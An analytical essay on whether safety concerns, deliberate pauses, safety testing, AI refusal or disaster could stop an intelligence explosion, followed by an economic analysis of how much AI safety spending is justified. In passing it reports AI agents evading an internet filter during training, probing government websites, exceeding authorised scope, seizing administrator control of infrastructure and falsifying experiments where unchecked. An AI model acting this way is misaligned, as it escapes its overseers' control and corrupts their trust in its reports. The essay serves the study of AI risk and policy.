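The more dangerous an intelligence explosion looks, the more reason people have to stop it. A disaster could also stop it without anyone deciding to, for example by destroying the data centres. David Chalmers allowed for both possibilities when he restated I. J. Good's argument, and his version makes it easier to tell which safety problems could stop an intelligence explosion and which would only slow it down.

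### Chalmers's argument and its exceptions

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
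2. Soon after AI arrives, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+ arrives, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, which people could eventually copy. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it much faster. The second premise assumes that people will build AI by a method they can improve, such as machine learning.

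The third premise, Good's loop, depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

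Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that keeps people or AI systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He does not count everything that could prevent superintelligence, because that would reduce his argument to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as disasters and resource shortages. Motivational defeaters arise when those who could build the next system do not want to, or when someone else prevents them. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any.

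An intelligence explosion could stop even if AI were perfectly safe, because of limits on chips and electricity or the diminishing returns to research that the philosopher David Thorstad emphasises. Safety problems could also stop it, since people may choose to slow down, safety requirements may become the slowest step in research, an AI system may decline to build a successor it cannot align, or a disaster may halt development.

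Chalmers's "before long" allows centuries and his "soon after" allows decades, so a ten-year worldwide ban would not contradict his conclusion. Such a ban could still matter a great deal for safety, since much of the danger comes from capability rising faster than anyone can learn to control it.

### When people choose to slow down

AI developers stopped parts of their work over safety concerns several times in late summer 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.

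| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From late September, until it is confident in added safeguards |
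| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

OpenAI's August pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that got past an internet filter during a training run and questioned an outside chatbot, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised.

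So motivational defeaters do occur, even among companies competing for customers. But the pauses of known length were short compared with what it would take to offset the acceleration in AI progress. A two-week pause takes up 4 percent of a year. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as they used to, and a developer that had doubled its pace would have to pause for six months of every year to return to its earlier average pace.

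Shelving a release affects the loop even less, because the loop runs on the models a company uses internally. A developer can withhold a model from the public and still have it write code for the next one, although a model that exceeds its authority is a poor choice for that job too. By 28 October, Zvi Mowshowitz was already looking ahead on thezvi to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic urged an industrywide pause in June and said in the same post that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to taking only the first of these steps on its own.

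Amodei warned that a persistent network of AI agents could take over the internet in about a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI echoed his call for a slowdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. President Trump called such concerns "a hoax", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a "distraction".

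On 29 September Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop its models. The auditors could still be useful, because a government can enforce such a limit only if someone outside the company can measure how fast development is going.

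A month later, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 what it would do without such a limit. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will pace development only if the whole industry does. Its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that produces the next AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

Pausing alone would be expensive for an AI company. Anthropic warns in the filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without similar constraints, and more than 80 percent of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic alone released nothing for six months, it would have no models that new left to sell. A pause by every company would cost each of them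 much less, because customers would have nothing newer to switch to.

Anthropic has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes. That is roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a month, whether or not it trains new models. During a pause, it could use the computing capacity to serve customers if demand for its existing models stayed high enough as they aged.

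News reports, including one in ETV Bharat, contrasted Amodei's call with METR's finding that the pace of progress had doubled. But METR compared progress over whole years, which cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down after 12 September, so the contrast is less damning than it looks. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default.

A slowdown in one country leaves the others free to continue. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not prevent the creation of advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. In Gan's illustrative example, a country six months behind gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from the spread of the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to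 copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leading country could therefore pause alone for a limited time without losing its lead.

Two countries could pause for longer if they paused together. In Gan's example, each country monitors the other for a secret restart, and the agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a restart costs no more than either country gains from the pause. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to catch up. By month 18.9, the follower could catch up in 6.9 months, and from then on adequate monitoring costs more than it is worth.

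Verified safety research by both sides would extend that limit to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. These limits are all well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China stop development from 2035 to 2040. The limit exists because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that also capped new chips could probably last longer. Rivals have reached comparable agreements before, including the American and Soviet limits on strategic arms.

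Growing compute also means that a pause can change the speed of an explosion more than its date. In Gan's equations, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff delays its end by only about five months, because the developer restarts with four times the compute and finishes in 11 months. After a five-year pause, the developer would have about a thousand times the compute and could finish in less than a month. Because the explosion would then be far more abrupt, a long pause helps only if people use it to learn how to control the systems or also stop adding chips.

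Lower safety investment makes a deliberate slowdown less likely. OpenAI and Anthropic paused after discovering what their agents had done, and a company that barely checked its agents would have seen no reason to stop. OpenAI also made better safeguards a condition for ending its September pause. A company with few people to build safeguards would face a longer pause and be more tempted to drop the condition. Neglect might instead cause a failure so visible that governments impose a slowdown, but only if people survive the failure.

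### When safety becomes the slowest step

A safety requirement could slow an intelligence explosion even if nobody wants to stop it. Suppose each new model takes eight months, six for capability research and two for safety tests. If AI makes the research ten times faster but the tests take as long as before, a new model takes 2.6 months. Development is then only about three times as fast as before, and even instant research could make it only four times as fast.

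The delay from safety testing adds up over many generations. Chalmers describes a case in which each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last and twice as fast. The first takes two years to produce its successor, the next takes one year, and the next six months. If this pattern continued, any number of generations would fit into four years, physics permitting. If each generation also needed a two-month safety test, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence would take about 12 years instead of four. Superintelligence would still arrive on Chalmers's timetable, but people would have at least two months with each new system before the next one replaced it.

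A developer could get around this limit by making a bigger change in each generation, because testing every new model restricts the number of steps but not their size. A better rule would require a test whenever capability rises by a set amount, including during training.

The tests slow development only if the developer waits for the results. Anthropic warns investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If safety were already the slowest step, the next model would not exist until the company had finished testing the last one. Somebody has to make every leading developer wait, or those that skip the tests will overtake the rest. A safety requirement therefore faces most of the same political obstacles as a pause, although it may be easier to defend because the wait ends when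 the model passes.

Misaligned models could also slow research, even without any rule, by doing it badly. An agent that falsifies an experiment wastes computing time, and people have to repeat its work. Developers would have to make their systems more trustworthy before they could automate more of the research. This is the best version of the argument because it doesn't depend on any agreement between companies. Every developer whose agents cheat has a selfish reason to fix the problem.

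However, developers only need to fix the faults that get in the way of capability research. An agent could report its test scores honestly because someone always checks them, and still pursue its own goals where nobody checks. Flaws that nobody detects don't slow developers down either. CBS News reports that Anthropic warns models could pass on their flaws to later models in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

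If lower safety investment halved the number of testers, a required two-month test might take four months, which would slow the explosion further as long as the developer waited. But a longer wait also makes skipping the test more tempting and gives companies a better argument against the requirement. Paying for faster tests shortens the delay but makes developers more likely to obey the rule.

### When an AI system declines to build its successor

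AI systems might themselves refuse to build more capable successors. Chalmers suggested that they could be disinclined to do so because people had designed them that way, or because they realised it was against their interests. Like people building AI, a system that builds a more capable one may be unable to pass on its goals or to stop the new system afterwards. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued on similar grounds that AI systems will not want to improve themselves.

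Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, turns this dilemma into an economic model. (Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, is not the Gan of the takeoff equations.) He imagines an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It starts with no power in a "jungle economy", where a more powerful agent can take everything a less powerful one has. Gans assumes that the system can improve only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and that only a system that specialises in gaining power can do so at the fastest rate.

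Suppose, for illustration, that the paperclip system can make 100 paperclips alone and 150 with a research specialist. A power specialist would be stronger than the paperclip system and would use everything it could seize to become even stronger, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip system therefore switches on the research specialist but not the power specialist. The research specialist makes the same choice for the same reason, so no system in the chain starts to accumulate power.

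Even if Gans is right, this would make an intelligence explosion much safer but would not stop it. In his model, research systems can keep switching on other research systems, and only the growth of power stops. AI systems would become more capable but would have to trade for whatever they needed, and Gans concludes that they could not make people worse off.

The incidents of 2026 make it hard to believe that AI systems would do research without also gaining power. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of part of the company's infrastructure, though nobody had given them the goal of gaining power. A system good enough at research to improve AI would probably also be good at getting into computers it could use.

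Gans raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that a very capable system might be better than people at writing its goals into a successor. He replies that the successor could never be certain it had enough power, so it would keep gathering more, using resources that the paperclip system would otherwise use. He leaves open the second objection, which is that a system might be able to improve itself while keeping its original goals. It would then face no threat from a successor, and the danger would return.

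A system could also run more copies of itself or use faster chips, which would make it more powerful without changing its goals. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, and argues that a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion even with only a limited gain in intelligence.

The most practical objection is that people may run the self-improvement loop regardless of what the system prefers. At Anthropic, people still supervise the research that Claude leads. If a model were reluctant to help, staff could retrain it, use a different model, or break the work into pieces too small to reveal their purpose. Claude models already help build more capable ones. For example, Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The dilemma may apply only to later systems with lasting goals and enough foresight to recognise the threat, but by then the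 explosion could be well under way.

An AI system could stop developers who wanted to continue only if it could overrule them, in which case they would already have lost control of it. A refusal that developers build in and respect is much safer, but it depends on their willingness to slow down.

A single system willing to build more capable successors might also be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers notes that if the first AI+ greatly valued creating such successors, an explosion might be inevitable. If a system with that goal came later, other AI+ systems might be able to hold it back. If ten developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of producing a system that declined to build successors, the chance that all ten systems declined would be about 35 percent.

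Safety research could weaken this obstacle to an intelligence explosion. A method that lets people align a more capable system might let an AI system do the same, which would remove its reason for refusing to build one. Cutting safety research would preserve that reason, but it would also make the AI system more likely to have goals its developers never intended. The developers would then be relying on a misaligned system to hold back for its own reasons, and they might be unable to tell an honest refusal from sabotage.

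### When a disaster stops development

A disaster could stop an intelligence explosion even if nobody chose to stop it. Chalmers mentions global war and a nanotechnology accident, and adds that AI systems might cause such a disaster themselves. How much AI development a disaster would stop depends on its size. The attack on Hugging Face delayed some of OpenAI's training for weeks, but other companies could continue.

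A much worse accident, such as one that shut down hospitals and payments across a continent, might persuade governments to halt development everywhere. Tom's Hardware reports that even Huang, who dismisses the companies' fears, said "we have to shut the labs down" if they cannot contain their experiments. A government could instead take over its leading AI companies and speed up their work, especially if it blamed a rival country for the accident.

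Physical destruction might not set AI back for long either. If a disaster destroyed nine tenths of the world's AI chips and the remaining stock then doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes for a developer's growth, it would recover in about 20 months. Damage to advanced chip factories could add years, but published research and some trained models would probably survive.

Only a catastrophe that ended or permanently crippled civilisation would reliably prevent an intelligence explosion, and it would also destroy what people hoped to protect by preventing one. Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers, raises the possibility that human life will end long before superintelligence arrives, in which case "we are doomed either way".

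Risk figures can hide this problem. The AI Futures Project's worked example has a 75 percent chance of permanent loss of control during the takeoff period. Suppose an unrelated disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, would by itself have a 50 percent chance of ending civilisation over the same months, and that the two hazards rise in proportion to each other. Whichever catastrophe came first would prevent the other. The chance of permanent loss of control would fall from 75 to 58 percent, which looks like an improvement, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 25 to 12.5 percent.

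The reason for a forecast therefore matters as much as the number. Two people might both put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 60 percent. If the first attributes the remaining 40 percent to governments agreeing on a lasting pause and the second attributes it to nuclear war, only the first forecast gives a reason to worry less.

Lower safety investment makes a disaster more likely, and so in a narrow sense it makes an intelligence explosion less likely, because a disaster could slow or end AI development. If a developer dismissed its containment staff and then caused an accident bad enough to end AI development, the accident would prevent an intelligence explosion but harm people in the process. A smaller disaster could leave people safer in the long run if it led to a lasting slowdown, but nobody can choose the size of an accident in advance.

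## How much safety investment the risk would justify, and who would pay

Governments already put a price on small risks of death when they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. American agencies use a value of about $10 million per life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save an average of one life.

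### Pricing a 1 percent risk

The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to AI. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head in the United States, which is about $85,000. If the danger comes in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at roughly 6 to 12 percent of GDP a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

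Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. That shows people will bear a large cost to avoid a risk of this size, though he notes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no safety budget can promise. Spending should rise only until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. Jones writes this condition as

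s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income people spend on reducing the risk, δ is the probability of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption (about 180). η is the effectiveness of spending, defined as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.018, which Jones takes to justify spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

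In his full model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, that spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, and that the danger arrives after ten years. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the best level ranges from 5.9 percent of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also give modest weight to future generations. Across 10 million random combinations of assumptions, the best level averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of them.

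### A problem with the units

These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person but lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which values a life in years of consumption but counts the cost of a ten-year programme as if it lasted one year.

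The table compares his results with a recalculation that counts all ten years of cost and changes nothing else.

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best spending in Jones's draft | Best spending with ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% | not reported | 15.8% |

With the correction, the first dollar spent at a 1 percent risk buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4 percent. Spending several percent of GDP is therefore justified only if the risk is much higher than the 1 percent Jones chose as a cautious figure, safety work is more effective, or future generations are given some weight. With the modest weight he considers, a 1 percent risk would still justify spending about 5 percent of GDP after the correction.

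None of this suggests that present budgets are too large. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending about $710 million a year on safety compute, or roughly $2 per American. That would be worth paying if it lowered each person's chance of death by 2 in 10 million. Showing that more spending would be worthwhile is much easier than finding the best level.

How much safety spending the risk justifies depends mostly on how much the first dollars reduce it. In Jones's formula, spending the first 1 percent of a year's GDP removes less than 1 percent of the removable risk. The benefit is far larger in Gan's model of the takeoff period, where one developer cuts its cumulative hazard by 38 percent by moving about a tenth of its compute into safety. At Anthropic's early 2026 spending, a tenth of compute costs about $1.8 billion a year, less than 0.01 percent of American GDP. Nobody has measured which model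 is closer to the truth, but if safety research works even a small fraction as well as Gan assumes, a 1 percent risk would easily justify spending the first few billion dollars.

### What people would give up to be safe

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They imagine AI that can do all human work and takes over decisions from people. If its goals match human interests, consumption might grow by 30 percent a year. They ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to be certain of that outcome.

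Growiec and Prettner estimate that people would be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less strange than it sounds, because consumption would be growing so fast that after about seven years the remaining eighth would equal everything people consume today, although those years would be very hard. Like Jones's $100,000, the figure is the value of removing the risk completely. Growiec and Prettner do not model how much safety the money could buy.

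Their results also depend heavily on how much people value becoming very rich. In the case above, extra wealth always adds to wellbeing, though by less each time, and people would accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction in exchange for the AI-driven boom. Growiec and Prettner consider it more realistic that wellbeing has a ceiling. People would then accept a chance of less than 1 in 100,000, because extra wealth could add too little wellbeing to make up for a higher risk of extinction.

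The two papers support the same direction of policy, but they don't independently confirm any particular budget. Jones's main case counts only people alive now, whereas Growiec and Prettner count wellbeing into the indefinite future. Both models also take the probability of catastrophe as an input.

### The weak basis of the risk figures

Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10 percent. The level of safety spending that would be justified depends heavily on which estimate is used. Counting ten years of cost, a 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year and a 10 percent risk would justify 15.8 percent, while a 1 percent risk would justify none.

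The period a respondent has in mind also matters. If 5 percent covers the rest of this century and the risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 0.7 percent per decade, which is below the level at which spending becomes worthwhile in the corrected calculation. If most of the danger comes within a few years of an intelligence explosion, nearly all of the 5 percent could fall in the next decade.

Being an expert at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Growiec and Prettner list guesses from prominent researchers that range from zero to almost 100 percent. They cite a study that traces part of the disagreement to how familiar experts are with the main safety arguments. In February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that AI contributes about 8 percentage points to the risk of near or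 total human extinction by 2100, but forecasters on such sites will never lose points for wrongly predicting survival.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise budget, but not to treat the risk as zero, because a risk of unknown size may still be large.

Another objection is that safety measures may delay the benefits of AI. Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. In an earlier paper, he found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced deaths from other causes. Suppose AI would halve a person's 1 percent chance of dying in a given year. A year's delay would then cost that person $50,000 on the scale used above, half the value of removing a 1 percent risk of extinction. Funding more safety researchers doesn't cause such a delay, but moving scarce chips to safety work may.

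### Floors and caps

Advocates of more safety work have proposed specific levels of investment without deriving them from the value of a life. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to put 25 percent of all their compute into safety research.

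The two proposals would require similar amounts of safety work, but they differ much more in how much compute they leave for capability research. Research and internal use took about 66 percent of Anthropic's compute in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues' rule would devote a third of that to safety, or 22 percent of the total, compared with roughly 4 percent now. A company could spend the other two thirds of its research budget on making models more capable. The AI Futures Project would also reserve 70 percent of compute for outside customers, leaving 5 percent for capability research.

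To discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety work, the AI Futures Project would have them publish the code and results of work they count towards the floor, with a few exceptions. A company that counted capability research would then pay for all of it and share the findings with its competitors. But companies may keep their best methods out of research they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to their best models. The group would start the floor at around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise it if the system worked.

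A cap on risk limits how much danger a company may create but lets the company decide how to stay within the limit. Under the AI Futures Project's cap of 1 percent a month for each company, three companies that ran the full risk for 18 months would together create about a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. The cap is so high because the group based it on what it thought American regulation might achieve instead of what the public should tolerate. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and points out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. By Jones's method, if losing control meant that everyone died, one company operating at its cap for a month would impose a cost on every American greater than a year's income.

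A monthly cap may also do little for long-term research. A developer close to its limit gains more this month from better monitoring than from a study whose results will protect people next year. Companies would also press the assessors for lower estimates, and the AI Futures Project considers that pressure hard to resist. Requiring a minimum amount of research could address the first problem, but not the pressure on assessors.

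### Taking compute from customers

Once a developer has committed its chips, using more of them for safety research leaves fewer for other work. Gan compares taking those chips from customers with taking them from capability research. He caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

If all the extra compute comes from customers, that limit allows the safety share to rise from 5 to 14.8 percent, while the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. In the earlier calculation, this increase cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, or to 51 percent if the safety compute was used early. If the risk starts at 25 percent, using the safety compute early cuts it to 14 percent.

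Customers give up 22 percent of their compute but lose only 11.5 percent of the value, because Gan assumes they drop the least valuable uses first. Further cuts of the same size would therefore lose them more value.

### Taking compute from capability research

Compute taken from capability research can run the same safety experiments as compute taken from customers, and taking it also delays the next dangerous model. The delay lets researchers learn more before that model arrives, but it also gives state hazard longer to build up. In Gan's main case, the extra learning outweighs the added exposure, so a chip taken from research lowers hazard by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

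Customers pay for this too, because better models reach them later. They also wait longer for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff period ends. How much that second wait costs depends on whether customers could use the chips:

- If they could use all of them at once, their share would jump to 95 percent, and each month of delay would be expensive. For the same loss of services, taking compute from research then removes about 26 percent less hazard than taking it from customers.
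- If they could use none of them, the delay would cost them only better models. Taking compute from research then removes about 32 percent more hazard.

The two sources cost the same if customers could use 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period.

At this modest level of sacrifice, where the resources for safety come from matters less than when they are used. Even if customers could use none of the freed chips, allowing cuts to research as well as to customer services lowers the risk only from 51.0 to 50.1 percent under the best early plan Gan finds. The source matters more when the sacrifice is larger. If customers may lose 69 percent of the value of their services, and could use all the freed chips, cutting research as well lowers the risk from 30 to 21 percent.

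Several changes to the assumptions settle the matter whatever customers could do with the freed chips.

| Change to Gan's main case | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research takes more than 64% of compute | Capability research |
| Research speed responds weakly to compute (exponent below 0.31) | Capability research |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | Capability research |
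| Customers may lose more than about 30% of the value of their services | Capability research |
| Capability research takes less than 42% of compute | Customers |
| Research speed responds strongly to compute (exponent above 0.85) | Customers |
| Safety research is less than about 14% as productive | Customers |

The first row holds because losing one percentage point of a large research programme causes little delay. In the third row, safety researchers need time more than they need chips, and slowing capability research gives them time. The last row reverses this because researchers learn almost nothing from the extra time.

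The answer also depends on how quickly extra services lose their value to customers, and Gan only assumes a rate. If the value falls faster than he assumes, drawing safety investment from research sacrifices less than drawing it from customers. If it falls more slowly, the reverse is true. The choice is the same whether the starting risk is 75 or 25 percent.

### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

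Gan argues that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which is above the 64 percent in the table. Anthropic could apparently sell more compute than it does, so Gan infers that it values the chips it keeps for research more than the revenue they would earn. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits Anthropic far more than the public.

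The accounts are weaker evidence than the 73 percent figure suggests, because it includes free users, safety research and staff use of Claude. Without free access, the share is about 66 percent, and without safety research it is about 62 percent, just below the point where the answer no longer depends on customers. Excluding staff use unrelated to research would lower it further. Gan accepts that the true share could be below 64 percent. Even at 62 percent, research would be the cheaper source unless customers could use most of the chips it released.

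The same reasoning might lead to a different answer for another company or another year. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to estimates Gan cites. A rule that permanently fixed the source could soon be out of date.

Another argument for protecting customers does not depend on these equations. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any intervention to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI and, if possible, to speed it up. If pacing becomes necessary, they would move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of present models. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly.

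### Who would make the choice

A regulator could set a safety share before knowing how productive safety research is. Gan tests fixed shares against 13 versions of how the research might work. In the ten where safety work does not also speed up capability, a share chosen in advance leaves the risk within 0.15 percentage points of what the best share chosen with hindsight would achieve, under the same limit on customers' losses. In the other three, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because the regulator could have required more safety research without exceeding that limit. These comparisons cover only the versions Gan tried, and they do not show that the remaining risk would be low.

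Gan studies a single regulated developer, but a company with rivals would make a different choice. If it were the only one to cut capability research, it could lose its lead, whereas taking chips from customers would cost it revenue without slowing its next model. Without regulation, it would probably take the chips from customers even where slowing research would harm society less. The White House accord of September 2026 does not change this, since it does not specify how much compute should go to safety.

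Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would make AI companies help pay for a benefit that everyone shares, and it could fund work outside those companies. But it might not reduce capability research, because a company could cut the compute it uses to serve customers instead. To ensure that capability research shrinks, a government would have to limit it directly or, as the AI Futures Project proposes, reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety.
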